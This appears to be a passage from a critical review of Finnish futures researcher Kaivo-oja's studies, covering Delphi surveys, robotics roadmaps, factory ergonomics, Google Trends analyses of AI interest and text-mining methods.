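Seven of the ten wild cards scored moderate for importance in Finland and three scored low. Of the weak signals, four scored high, five moderate and one low. The highest score, 3.78 out of 5, went to new farming methods for coping with climate change. Myllylä and colleagues recommended giving the most attention to four wild cards that combined moderate importance with poor preparation: the disappearing grid, the algae disease, the collapse of fisheries, and fuel made from waste by microscopic factories.

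A wild card should seem improbable, so some of these items do not fit the project's own definition. Experts considered the collapse of fisheries highly likely in the long term, and a cheap new water filter highly likely in both the short and long term. The fisheries item is also a clear case of what Hiltunen calls gradual change, since the decline was already under way.

Despite its title, the survey was not a Delphi survey in the usual sense. According to Khodyakov (2023), researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to obtain a reliable consensus among experts, often as a substitute for missing evidence. Its four main features are anonymity, repeated rounds, feedback to participants and a statistical summary of the group's answers. In the iKnow survey, respondents could not see one another's answers or revise their own. Myllylä and colleagues acknowledge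 this but argue that the project as a whole, with its workshops and interviews, formed a Delphi process. That reading is generous, because the scores come from a single questionnaire and cannot show whether experts would have changed their minds after hearing the reasons for other views.

Large official surveys have related weaknesses. *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (2022) finds that organisers differ in whether they ask experts for their reasons and in how they pass those reasons on between rounds. A possible political explanation is that organisers need to show that many experts took part. The more serious limit on the Finnish results is the small private-sector group, whose opinions Myllylä and colleagues say they could not analyse reliably.

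### Combining experts with a crowd

Kaivo-oja and Teemu Santonen have tried to widen the range of people who take part in Delphi studies. *The Crowdsourcing Delphi* (Santonen, Kaivo-Oja and Myllylä 2013) starts from Harold Sackman's 1970s criticisms of the Delphi method. Sackman objected that organisers chose panels without proper justification, asked unclear questions and steered participants towards agreement. He thought an ordinary opinion poll could be more valid.

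Their solution was to ask the crowd a few core questions and the experts the detailed ones, because members of the public will not answer a long questionnaire. The crowd can also put questions to the experts. If the two groups answer different questions, researchers cannot see where they disagree, so the design would be stronger if the experts answered the core questions as well.

The team illustrated the idea with a study of the outlook for Arctic marine technology in Finland to 2030. They invited about 350 experts, and 137 people took part in interviews, survey rounds or workshops. The experts used a Boston Consulting Group matrix to sort ten branches of the industry by expected growth and market share. More than half saw environmental technology, including oil-spill response, as a "star", with high growth and a high share. Shipbuilding was a "cash cow", a steady source of income in a slow-growing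 market. About 65 percent considered oil and gas exploration a "question mark", with high growth but an uncertain position for Finland.

Santonen and colleagues call the new method better and probably more efficient than the conventional one, but concede that the case did not make full use of crowdsourcing. It was mainly an expert study, so it could not test the claim. In another paper titled *The Crowdsourcing Delphi*, Santonen and Kaivo-oja (2022) defined the method more formally and added a framework for choosing between combinations of Delphi and crowdsourcing. Their latest version, in *The Crowdsourcing Delphi Methodology* (Santonen and Kaivo-Oja, 2026), is for public administration and alternates between generating ideas and narrowing them down. It also gives more weight to legitimacy, on the grounds that a wider group should have a say in decisions that affect it. Unlike this argument,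 the claim about quality depends on the crowd making better forecasts. Testing it would require asking a conventional panel and a combined one the same questions, then comparing their answers with what happened.

### Checking the surveys against events

An expert panel can establish what informed people believe at a given time and where they disagree. Their agreement is weaker evidence about the future, because they may all rely on the same information. Scenarios can help an organisation test whether a plan would work under different conditions, but detail and consistency do not make a scenario more likely to come true.

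No published follow-up seems to compare Kaivo-oja's scenarios or panels with later events, but a few items in the two Finnish studies are now old enough for a rough check. One of the iKnow weak signals was President Obama's goal of a million electric cars on US roads by 2015, which the country missed by more than half. The experts had rated the signal's importance for policy, not the chance that the United States would succeed, so the miss does not count against them. They also gave low importance to a wild card in which cheap algae fuel replaces oil by 2030. In late 2026 that looks sensible, but Myllylä and colleagues attribute the low score to Finland's poor conditions for growing algae, not to doubts about the technology.

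In the maritime study, Santonen and colleagues reported that the panel considered Finnish–Russian co-production important for the coming years, and recommended cooperation with the Kronstadt shipyard near St Petersburg. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the EU sanctions that followed ruled out that cooperation. The panel's interest in icebreakers has proved better founded, as Finland and the United States agreed in October 2025 that Finnish yards would build some for the US Coast Guard. The 2013 paper contains no alternative strategy for a break with Russia, which a wild card analysis could have supplied.

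## Studies of robots, artificial intelligence and digital business

From the mid-2010s, Kaivo-oja increasingly wrote about the digital technologies that companies were adopting. The earliest such paper listed by CSAuthors, from 2015, is about how big data and the Internet of Things (machines and objects connected to a network) affect organisations. Many later ones deal with Industry 4.0, the idea that a fourth industrial revolution is under way, in which networked sensors, robots and software run much of the factory.

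### Robots and the future of work

*Futures of Robotics. Human Work in Digital Transformation* (Kaivo-oja, Roth and Westerlund, 2017) reviews trends in robotics, analyses scenarios for people and working life, and presents three technology roadmaps. It ends with the economic, social and political challenges for labour policy in the European Union. An earlier preprint by Kaivo-oja and Roth, *The Technological Future of Work and Robotics*, covers much of the same material. The published article adds the EU's robotics strategy as background to the policy discussion.

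A technology roadmap charts expected technical developments over time and what each depends on. The three roadmaps in the article cover robotics, digitalisation, and information and communication technology (ICT). A hospital delivery robot, for example, depends on all three fields. It needs reliable wheels and sensors (robotics), an electronic record of what each ward has ordered (digitalisation) and a network that coordinates it with the lifts (ICT), so a delay in the network would also delay the robot.

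The robotics roadmap covers industrial robots, such as welding arms in car factories, and service robots, which clean, deliver or help with care. Such a chart can show what has to be ready before a robot can do a job. Whether an employer then buys the robot also depends on wages and prices. Because the scenarios allow for that uncertainty, they are harder to prove wrong than a single forecast.

Later evidence suggests that the two kinds of robot have spread at different speeds. According to Eurofound's *Automation, AI and the future of work*, part of its yearbook for 2024, robots were still concentrated in large companies and manufacturing, while service robots were at an early stage, particularly in smaller companies. Robots were changing jobs rather than eliminating them, as workers moved from repetitive tasks to supervision, problem-solving and technical support. That fits an article about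 the transformation of human work, but the evidence concerns robots and does not cover the office and programming work that language models were doing by late 2026.

Kaivo-oja also reviewed individual technologies. The University of Turku lists 2019 publications by him on collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, and digital twins, which are computer models that receive data from a real machine or building. Such reviews are useful for learning what engineers consider possible, but less so for judging when it will happen, since the people who write about a technology are often developing or selling it.

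In 2017 he was starting work with the German institute Fraunhofer ISI on the Radical Innovation Breakthrough Inquirer, a technology foresight project funded by the European Commission. His contributions included a working paper on global value-producing networks. In a 2018 conference paper on the same subject, he and Osmo Kuusi used backcasting, which works backward from a future state to the steps that would lead to it.

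### The Valokynä interview

Kaivo-oja was more outspoken in his 2017 interview with Minna Innala for Valokynä. Innala writes that he first trained as an economist and has a master's degree in social sciences, which neither of his university biographies mentions. Much of the article paraphrases him, so a few of the opinions may be Innala's own.

He argued that big data was not enough and that Finland needed a "data lake", a store that combines information from as many sources as possible, including unstructured material such as text. If researchers used data from the World Bank, the OECD, MIT and the Japanese science policy institute NISTEP together, they would see things they would miss in any one source. Companies could use the lake to look for export markets and test business models and strategies.

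The difficulty is that nobody can guarantee that everything in a data lake is correct. Kaivo-oja asked who would take the trouble to organise the data so well that people would dare to swim in the lake. He wanted Statistics Finland to take the lead and thought the country should aim to build the world's best data lake, starting with health and social services, the labour market and education.

One proposed use was to match people's training and experience with vacancies, which he thought would easily solve the mismatch between education and jobs. This was optimistic, because better matching helps when employers and applicants do not know about each other, but not when the job is in another city or pays too little. Pooling health and employment records also raises privacy questions, which he does not discuss in the interview.

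Kaivo-oja said that Finland should be ashamed of its progress on industrial strategy. Sweden had a very clear Industry 4.0 strategy and people in Denmark saw robots as a way to save the welfare state, while Finland was taking a "digital leap" without knowing what it wanted to use digitalisation for. He called for a strategy on the German model, or even one like Japan's Society 5.0, which extends the idea from industry to all of society. He warned that a country could not jump to the fourth industrial revolution without mastering the first three.

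Kaivo-oja was judging plans and gave no figures on robots or productivity in Finland and Sweden, so the interview does not show that Swedish factories were ahead. Finland published a national artificial intelligence strategy later that year, which addressed part of his complaint.

Two of his predictions have held up fairly well. He expected robots, by which he meant AI applications, to teach both people and other robots. By 2026 people were practising languages with chatbots, and developers were training new models on text that older models had written. He also said a workplace would no longer be a place. The pandemic made this true for many office workers three years later, but most factory workers still had to work on site.

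### Human work in Finnish factories

Besides EL-TRAN, Kaivo-oja worked on Manufacturing 4.0, another Strategic Research Council project. The council also helped to fund his most detailed study of factories, *Human work in the shift to Industry 4.0* (Reiman, Kaivo-oja and colleagues, 2023), which examined how manufacturers take account of people when they introduce new technology.

Experts from three industrial networks suggested 32 companies that had adopted such technology early, and 15 took part. Four were small, four medium-sized and seven large, and their products included food, vehicles and drugs. Each company filled in a questionnaire. The researchers then interviewed 25 managers and senior experts between June and November 2020, and in January 2021 they presented their preliminary findings to 13 experts from ten of the companies.

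Their subject was human factors and ergonomics, the study of how people interact with the other parts of a system. It covers both a worker's posture at a bench and the design of a whole production line, and it aims to improve well-being and performance. The companies mostly knew about posture, and treated ergonomics as a matter for health and safety staff, whose data covered sick leave, heavy lifting and awkward postures. Only two companies had started looking for new technology to improve the work itself, both after sick leave had risen.

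Reiman and colleagues used a theory by the economist David Teece to divide the adoption of technology into three phases. They then drew up a road map of what ergonomics experts should do in each.

| Phase | What the companies did | What the road map recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: looking for new technology | Searched without ergonomics experts and used mainly health and safety data | Analyse what users need and plan who will provide ergonomics expertise later |
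| Seizing: designing it for the factory | Asked health and safety staff about personal risks and legal requirements | Compare the technology with human abilities, and define skills, work methods and the risks of too much or too little strain |
| Shifting: putting it into use | Relied on the same staff and on incomplete design documents | Analyse the workload, check work instructions and plan how to collect further data |

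This work describes a procedure for managers that applies as much to a robot as to a new scheduling program. Unlike the robotics roadmaps of 2017, it does not forecast anything.

The interviews are good evidence of how managers think about ergonomics. Because these companies were pioneers, others probably do no better, but the study did not include any for comparison. It also left out shop-floor workers, who might have described the same machines differently. Reiman and colleagues had not tested the road map in a factory, and they acknowledge that their material cannot show whether better ergonomics would make companies more competitive.

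### What Google searches show about AI

In *Understanding Global AI Hype Phenomena with Big Data Analytics*, a conference paper that was not peer reviewed, Santonen and Kaivo-oja (2023) used Google Trends to track public interest in 17 AI technologies from 2004 onwards. They drew a "hype curve" for each technology and sorted the curves into rising and falling. Kaivo-oja had already worked on a better-known version of the idea, the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle", in which expectations of a technology rise sharply, collapse and then partly recover.

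The 17 search terms were "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "natural language processing", "computer vision" and 13 narrower ones such as "deep learning", "speech recognition" and "pose estimation". None of them refers to generative AI, language models or ChatGPT, so the list misses much of what people were excited about when the paper was presented at a conference in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release.

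In a follow-up, *Global Interest in Artificial Intelligence*, Santonen and Kaivo-oja (2024) used the same search terms to compare countries. They write that AI "will increasingly shape what we see, believe, and do", and treat searches as a sign of how far it has reached the general public. Google Trends gives the country with the highest share of searches for a term a score of 100 and scales the others to it. For example, if 20 of every million searches in Nepal are for "deep learning" and no country has a higher share, Nepal scores 100. A country with 10 per million scores 50, even if it has many more searches in total.

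Of the 250 countries and territories in Google Trends, 80 scored above zero for at least one term. Singapore, South Korea, China and the United States ranked high, as expected. Nepal, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Kenya, Sri Lanka, Pakistan and Bangladesh also ranked high, which Santonen and Kaivo-oja take as a sign of growing interest in less developed countries.

Language may explain part of this. *Google Trends Data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI website, explains that Google offers "topics", which group a term with its equivalents in other languages. Santonen and Kaivo-oja describe their terms as keywords. If they entered these as English words rather than topics, countries that teach computing in English would score higher than those that teach it in Spanish. Only 14 percent of the countries and territories in Latin America and the Caribbean appeared in the results, compared with 63 percent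 in South Asia. China's score is also hard to interpret, because the government blocks Google and the few people who get round the block are not typical.

The link with GDP was weak for total scores (a rank correlation of 0.29) and moderate for average rankings (0.37 in absolute value). It was strongest for the most specialised terms and absent for "artificial intelligence". The method could explain this pattern, because Google reports no data when a place has too few searches for a term, and the study ranked places without data last. Many small economies would rank last for a rare term such as "pose estimation" for that reason alone.

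Santonen and Kaivo-oja also compared the rankings with 39 indicators of how ready governments and industries are for AI. Eleven indicators correlated weakly or moderately with the rankings, and the number of AI research papers had the strongest correlation. They conclude that responsive governments and strong technology sectors stimulate public interest, but the correlations do not show which came first. With 39 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, about two would appear significant by chance.

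Search data can show when and where people looked something up but not why, since a person who searches for "facial recognition" may want to install it, write an essay about it or avoid it. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* describes a broader approach. To check Gartner's view that generative AI had passed its peak, Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez combined Google searches with data on investment, new companies, website traffic and media coverage. The data did not support Gartner's view.

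Kaivo-oja and Ainamo (2023), in *Quadruple Helix Stakeholders´Interest in the Global Landscape of Artificial Intelligence*, divided interest in AI between industry, government, universities and civil society. Their labels for the four groups, such as "Law & Government", resemble the subject categories in Google Trends. If the labels come from there, the results classify searches by subject rather than by who made them, so a student looking up AI law would count as government.

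### Text mining and weak signals

Kaivo-oja has also used computers to analyse large collections of text, partly for regional policy. Under the EU's smart specialisation policy, regions concentrate investment in a few fields where they are strong. In the Valokynä interview, he proposed a data-based survey of who knows what in Finland, which would also help to find partners elsewhere in Europe. A year later, he, Levan Bzhalava and Sohaib Hassan published a text-mining study of start-ups. From 2019 to 2021, he led the EU project Smart Specialization Strategy Tools with Big Data, which was part of the Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme.

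The three also worked on a study of digitalisation in four industries, which appeared in 2022. It used co-word analysis, a method that maps a field by counting how often keywords occur in the same documents. In their 2024 paper, Santonen and Kaivo-oja list the key technologies it identified:

| Technology | Manufacturing | Education | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | yes | yes | yes | yes |
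| Machine learning | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Internet of Things | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Augmented reality | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Virtual reality | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Blockchain | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloud computing | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3D printing | yes | no | no | no |

They conclude that AI is a driving technology in all four industries. The Internet of Things is also one by the same measure. The method identifies what people write about together, but it does not show what changes an industry.

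In a 2024 article in *Futures*, Bzhalava, Kaivo-oja and Hassan combined keyword analysis with topic modelling. A topic model sorts documents by theme, using groups of words that tend to occur together. The one they chose, CorEx (short for "correlation explanation"), starts by measuring how strongly the words in a collection depend on one another:

TC(X) = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X)

Here each Xᵢ indicates whether a given word occurs in a document, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the words occurred independently, TC would be zero. CorEx searches for topics Y that maximize TC(X) − TC(X | Y), so that little dependence between the words remains once the topic is known. For instance, "sensor" and "maintenance" may often appear together because both belong to texts about monitoring machines, and a topic for machine monitoring would explain that dependence.

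Weak signals are hard for such a model to detect. A new idea appears in few documents, so the model may merge it with an older topic or miss it. By the time the idea forms a clear topic, many people have probably noticed it. The model also cannot predict which ideas will grow.

Another article in *Futures*, from 2025, therefore complements the text analysis with entrepreneurs' judgements of the growth potential of weak signals in digital business. Entrepreneurs know things about customers and costs that rarely appear in published text, but they may overrate the technologies they have invested in.

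### Generative AI and leadership

In *Generative AI for Visionary Leadership*, Villman and Kaivo-oja (2024) asked 25 experts in management, leadership, AI and foresight where generative AI could help leaders who work with a vision of the future. The experts assessed how desirable and feasible its use would be in five parts of this work: formulating a vision, communicating it, integrating it into the organisation, realising it and learning from it.

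The experts saw the most promise in AI for communicating a vision and learning from experience with it, and the least for formulating one. Some of them were foresight specialists, whose job is to help organisations formulate visions, and they may have been reluctant to leave that work to AI.

Villman and Kaivo-oja call the survey, which had 25 respondents, a pilot study. If 15 of them (60 percent) had favoured a particular use, the share in a wider population could be anywhere from about 41 to 77 percent, even if the sample were random. In the acknowledgements of *Generative AI for Visionary Leadership*, they thank two technology networks and a Facebook group on foresight methods for their support. If the respondents came from these groups, they probably knew more about AI than most managers and were more interested in it.

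A small expert survey like this can suggest which uses of AI deserve a closer look, but to show that AI improves leadership, researchers would have to compare organisations that use it with others that do not. The feasibility ratings depend on what the models can do, and the models have improved a great deal since the first half of 2024. The question of whether leaders should leave their vision to a machine has changed less.

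### Ethical AI in community assistance

In 2025 Kaivo-oja co-wrote the conference paper *FAMILIE – Scalable Community Assistance with Ethical AI in Smart Cities*. The University of Turku lists Mika Laakkonen as first author, followed by Ville Pietiläinen, Kaivo-oja, Minna Vanhanen and Hanna-Leena Huttunen. *FAMILIE* moves the discussion of AI from companies to residents, who face partly different ethical questions. An assistant that knows about a person's health and daily routine can offer more useful help, but that information could harm the person if someone misused it.

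Kaivo-oja and his co-authors had raised a similar problem in their factory study, noting that smart technology lets employers collect data on workers' health and performance. He does not appear to have published on the control or safety of advanced AI.
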